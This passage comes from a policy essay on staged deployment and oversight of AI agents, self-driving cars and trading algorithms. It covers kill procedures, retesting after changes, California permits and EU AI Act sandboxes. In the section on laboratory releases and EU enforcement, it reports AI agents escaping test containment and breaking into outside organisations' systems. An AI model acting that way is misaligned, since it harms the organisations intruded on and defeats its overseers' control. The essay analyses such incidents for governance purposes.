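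2. **Finish or cancel shared tasks.** Staff list every job in progress and decide each one. They might let the IT agent finish closing a former employee's account, but they should cancel every payment that has not left the overnight queue.
3. **Revoke permissions.** This includes the agents' passwords, scheduled tasks, waiting approvals and any subagents. Otherwise, a message left in a queue could restart the work the next morning.
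4. **Hand over.** Clerks receive the open cases with their deadlines and a note of what the agents have already done. Customers and partner companies need a person to contact.
5. **Repair records.** Staff compare the payroll with contracts and bank statements, correct the mistakes and tell the people affected. They should not rely on the agents' own account of what they finished.

If the agents are doing serious harm, the company should revoke their permissions immediately and deal with unfinished jobs later. Knight Capital needed to disconnect its servers before it understood the fault. A robotaxi's emergency stop also has to move the car out of the traffic lane.

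The company should decide beforehand who can order a stop and what observation justifies it. A clerk who has to prove the agents are at fault will probably wait too long. False alarms are disruptive when thirty offices have to take over their agents' work at once, so it also helps if staff can stop one function, such as payments, and leave the others running. They can do this safely only if they know which agents depend on that function.

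### Which stage to return to

When a system changes, it should return to the earliest stage whose results may no longer hold. The size of the code change is a poor guide to how far back to go, because changing one word in a prompt can affect every decision.

| Change | Return to |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy for a machine or road controller | Simulation |
| New language model, prompt, tool, permission or partner | Sandbox, with the whole team |
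| New sensor or source of live data, with the agents unchanged | Shadow operation |
| New kind of site, less supervision or more authority | Pilot |
| More copies in familiar conditions | The last step of the expansion, after a load test |
| Exact return to a tested team, with compatible records and partners | General use, with extra monitoring |

From there, the system should pass through the later stages again. Qin and colleagues' simulation especially supports repeating shadow operation, which revealed 40% of the upgrade faults that sandbox tests had missed. Screening every upgrade in this way lowered the robot's task success from 72.9% to 67.4%, but no unsafe upgrade got through. Without screening, the share of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. These results come from one simulated robot arm, so the percentages probably won't carry over to office teams.

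Repeating a stage can take less time than it did at first, because the company can reuse its test cases, fault injections and logs, and concentrate on what the change could affect. Its count of clean runs still restarts at zero. In an emergency, the company can tighten a limit immediately, for example by having a clerk handle all part-time salaries, and test the effect afterwards.

For the new way of recording salaries, the agents would return to the sandbox, where testers would cover part-time contracts and all four combinations of HR and finance agents. The new team would then run in shadow operation for at least one full payroll month, while a clerk compared its figures with the actual payments. After that, the team could take over one office.

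## Who decides when a system may advance

So far, the onboarding company has run its own checkpoints. It writes the claim, picks the thresholds, reads the logs and decides whether the agents move on. Huo and colleagues found that developers of language-model agents generally work this way. Sometimes an operator or a government also has to agree, so that someone other than the people who want to launch can refuse.

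| | Developer: Anthropic | Operator: Tennessee's traffic centre | Government: California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The company | Centre staff, with a checklist | The state, through its rules and permits |
| Who sees the evidence | Company staff and anyone they invite | Centre staff and the developers | State officials, largely through company reports |
| Who can stop the system | The company | Centre staff, whose software also checks every set of limits | The state, for all or part of a fleet |
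| What follows an incident | The company investigates and chooses the remedy | A corrected version repeats the live-data test and the checklist | The state can narrow, suspend or withdraw the permit |

The operator is often the best placed of the three to notice problems, since it watches the system every day and hears the complaints. But it may not be able to judge the policy itself. In Tennessee, the researchers who had trained the agents did that.

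### Staged releases at the laboratories

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and instead gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic in effect ran a limited-access pilot before moving to general use with safeguards.

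Outsiders had little say in either step. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes the EU pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos that spring, while OpenAI was reportedly offering access to its own latest model. A regulator in that position sees whichever models the companies choose to show it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. This makes sense because a laboratory's own agents can do damage before any customer has seen them. But a waiting period does not set a standard the model must meet, so it helps only if someone has decided beforehand which findings would extend it. Even then, a fault that appears once a month on average has a 63% chance of not appearing in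 14 days.

Both measures limit who may use a model and when. Anthropic studies how agents behave in groups, but neither measure, as announced, makes a release depend on a test of many agents working together. A company that builds a team of Claude agents still has to run that test itself.

The response to an incident also depends heavily on the laboratory. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* reports that, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and announced that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Only Anthropic had the records needed for that search. A legal duty to report does not guarantee disclosure. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU officials admitted OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an earlier escape in May.

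### Rules for trading algorithms

Financial regulators have dealt with fast, interacting software for much longer. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, and its steps are unusually concrete:

1. The firm tests the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, and checks that it works with the exchange's systems.
2. A person whom senior management has designated authorises the launch.
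3. Before the launch, the firm sets limits on how many securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and how many exchanges it uses.
4. Staff monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
5. A "kill function" lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders, at every exchange if necessary.

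A firm must also stress-test its systems each year at twice its highest message volume from the previous six months. Several of these rules address what went wrong at Knight Capital.

The firm must set limits before the launch, but it still chooses most of the values. If it sets them very generously, it can comply and lose a huge sum in the first hour. Each firm also tests only its own algorithms, and a market can fail even if every algorithm in it does what its designers intended. On 6 May 2010, the main US share index fell by about 9% during the day and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The two US market regulators concluded in a joint report that a large automated sale of futures contracts had set off rapid selling by other programs. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed.

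No trading firm could have ordered that pause for everyone. A separate EU law therefore requires exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move too sharply. Similarly, the payroll program can halt the onboarding agents' access to payroll by rejecting all their commands.

### California's permits

In California, two agencies decide when self-driving cars may advance to the next stage. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. An applicant must describe the roads, speeds and weather its cars can handle, and the permit covers only those conditions. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge for rides.

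A minimum test distance is easy to check but provides little evidence of safety. The DMV's April 2025 draft of the state's new rules required 50,000 miles of testing before a company's cars could move on to the next permit. If the cars cover that distance without an injury crash, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 60 such crashes per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The requirement would expose a system that is badly unready, but officials have to judge the company's safety case to make finer distinctions.

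Regulators also have to trust what the company shows them. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It accused Cruise of first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging, an accusation Cruise disputed. Regulators need their own access to the raw records, because a company under pressure has an incentive to present its evidence selectively.

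The DMV can also restrict a deployment without suspending it entirely. Two months before that crash, it had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. The DMV's November 2026 order against Waymo covered only freeways, so service on city streets could continue.

Cities have much less power. San Francisco opposed the expansion of paid driverless rides in August 2023, but the state commission approved it, leaving the city to deal with problems such as stuck ambulances.

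### Regulatory sandboxes and real-world tests in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a regulatory sandbox is a supervised arrangement between a company and a public authority, not a closed copy of an office, and it can include tests on real people. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives the current text, including the July 2026 amendments. Before putting a system on the market, the company agrees a plan with the authority and tests the system under that plan for a limited time. The authority gives guidance throughout and can suspend the tests, temporarily or permanently, if nothing else will reduce a serious risk.

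The company remains liable for any damage to other people, but it cannot receive an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This seems reasonable because the company has less reason to hide a fault from the authority and still cannot pass the cost of the fault to a victim.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the tests and results. Other officials must take the report "positively into account" when they later assess the system, and the public can read it only if both the company and the authority agree. The report does not certify that the system is safe. Singh and colleagues class regulatory sandboxes as a source of documented evidence about process, which cannot by itself validate a system technically. The report might show that officials watched 200 onboardings, but the plan determines whether any of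 them included a part-time contract.

Each EU member state must have access to a regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original law required, so some companies will have to wait for one. The EU's AI Office may also open a sandbox for the whole Union, mainly for systems whose provider built the underlying general-purpose model. Small firms would have priority there.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers real-world tests of "high-risk" systems outside a regulatory sandbox. This legal category includes certain uses in recruitment, education and credit scoring. The company must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the plan must describe, among other things, the test's aims, method and monitoring, and the places, people and period involved. If the authority does not answer within thirty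 days, the test counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*. Where silence counts as approval, a pilot can go ahead without the authority having read the plan.

Other conditions resemble the limits of a good pilot. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The company must report any serious incident and either reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test.

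Whether these rules apply depends on what the agents do. The onboarding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category, because they record contracts and set up pay for people the company has already hired. They would probably be high-risk if they screened applicants or decided dismissals, as the shop manager Luna did. A European version of the Interstate 24 controller would probably be high-risk too, because the category includes safety components in road traffic management. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.

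That regulation also extended Article 60 to more products and added Article 60a for products, such as cars, that the EU mainly regulates through separate laws. Member states may allow real-world tests of these products if they first adopt a framework for them, and the authority must agree to a plan for each test. The new article repeats most of Article 60's safeguards but omits the requirement that decisions be reversible. The omission is realistic, since nobody can reverse a car's decision to enter a crossing, but it makes safety more dependent on the other limits.

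The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. ACT, a technology trade group, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys. Until those dates, a company can run a supervised test against requirements that are not yet binding on it. Neither Article 57 nor Article 60 sets a maximum failure rate, so the plan has to set one.

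### Whether an escape counts as research

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this exemption survived the July amendments. The escapes of 2026 do not fit clearly into either category, because the developers had meant to contain their tests but the agents reached real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had not intended its experiment to involve the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

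The European Commission interprets its powers broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. It also told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He argues that the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover such escapes.

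Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rejects any reading of the Act that would leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. This is surely right as policy, since an organisation that an agent breaks into suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale, but the text is less clear. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is product legislation built around market entry, and that using its powers on unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation. A court could accept Uuk's purpose and still find that the Act's wording does not cover these models.

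Lawyers and politicians also disagree about what the AI Office could do if the Act applies. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex that the Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office can ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine a provider that refuses.

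Withdrawal is also poorly suited to accidents in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin notes that a company can respond that it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit suggests clarifying which precautions regulators could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has solved the safety problem. Such a restriction would be closer to a checkpoint, because it would limit what the next test could affect.

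As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating, but it was referring to this information-gathering step. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

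Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Commission asked, among other things, whether providers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. Checking the answers will take expertise. The responsible unit has 36 people, according to The Next Web, and the first requests went to more than 30 companies.

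### Models, systems and groups

Nearly all these checks apply to something with a single owner. The AI Act regulates a model or a system, the trading rules regulate a firm's algorithms, and California issues permits to a company. An owner may run many copies of its system, but nobody has to show how its agents behave with another owner's. If the onboarding company buys its HR, IT and finance agents from three suppliers, each supplier can pass its own review without anyone having tested whether a deliberately wrong salary would reach the payroll.

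The 2026 Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and governments, addresses this gap more directly. Its companion report on AI agents lists ten principles, including multi-agent stability and validated deployment, which means that decisions to deploy agents should be based on testing. The report also draws on practice at the leading developers. According to the report, methods for groups of agents are less mature than those for single agents and are still being researched.

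Regulators therefore have no standard group test to require yet. They could still require a company to test its whole team of agents in the configuration that will go live, and to report every run. The Consensus does not oblige anyone to do this, since its contributors present it as scientific advice, not policy.

### The case for outside checks, and its costs

The basic argument for outside checks is that the developer pays for a delay while other people pay for much of the harm. Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $1 million and would certainly find a fault that has a 2% chance of causing $200 million of damage. If the company would have to pay only $10 million of that, its expected loss from the fault is $200,000, so it saves money by launching without the extra testing. But the total expected loss, including other people's, is $4 million, so the testing would be worth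 its cost.

Stricter liability would narrow that gap, but it applies only after damage has occurred and helps only if the company can pay. Benifei wants clearer rules backed by enforcement and fines high enough to deter violations. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that current safeguards are "entirely inadequate" and that even laboratory staff feel powerless to control the pace of change. Some developers agree that they should not decide alone, and Faegre Drinker reports that the chief executive of Google DeepMind has called for an oversight body. The Singapore Consensus says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that a lack of incentives is at least as much of a problem as a lack of knowledge.

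Outside checks also cost money. In the July regulation, EU legislators acknowledged that compliance had been more burdensome than expected, partly because the technical standards were late. A company that must comply with a rule before the standard is written has to pay lawyers to predict what the standard will require. These costs are a good reason to publish the tests before making them compulsory, but a weaker reason to have no tests.

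Delaying release can also lead to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modeled selling automated cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The early release saved more lives in nearly every scenario, sometimes hundreds of thousands. But this policy requires knowing that the cars are 10% safer, and Kalra and Paddock had already shown that it is impractical to establish such a small difference in deaths by test driving. The model supports releasing a system whose advantage is small but well established, not one whose advantage rests only on the developer's word.

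The objection about large firms is harder to answer, because a fixed cost takes a bigger share of a small company's budget. ACT says many of its members will outgrow the legal definition of a small business long before they have a large platform's compliance staff. The EU has responded with simplified paperwork, priority access to regulatory sandboxes and help for somewhat larger firms. These measures reduce the disadvantage, but a three-person company's finance agent can empty a bank account as quickly as a large company's. The amount of testing should therefore depend on what the agents can affect. A small firm could avoid most of the expense by accepting a low spending limit and an overnight delay on payments, and pay for more testing only when it wanted those restrictions lifted.

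An outside body can be useful without choosing every threshold. It could require the onboarding company to file its claim and decision rule before testing, and to hand over complete logs afterwards, including those from failed runs. The company would still decide what was good enough, but outsiders could check that it followed its own rule. For agents that can move large sums or close a road, the body should also be able to refuse to let the system advance.
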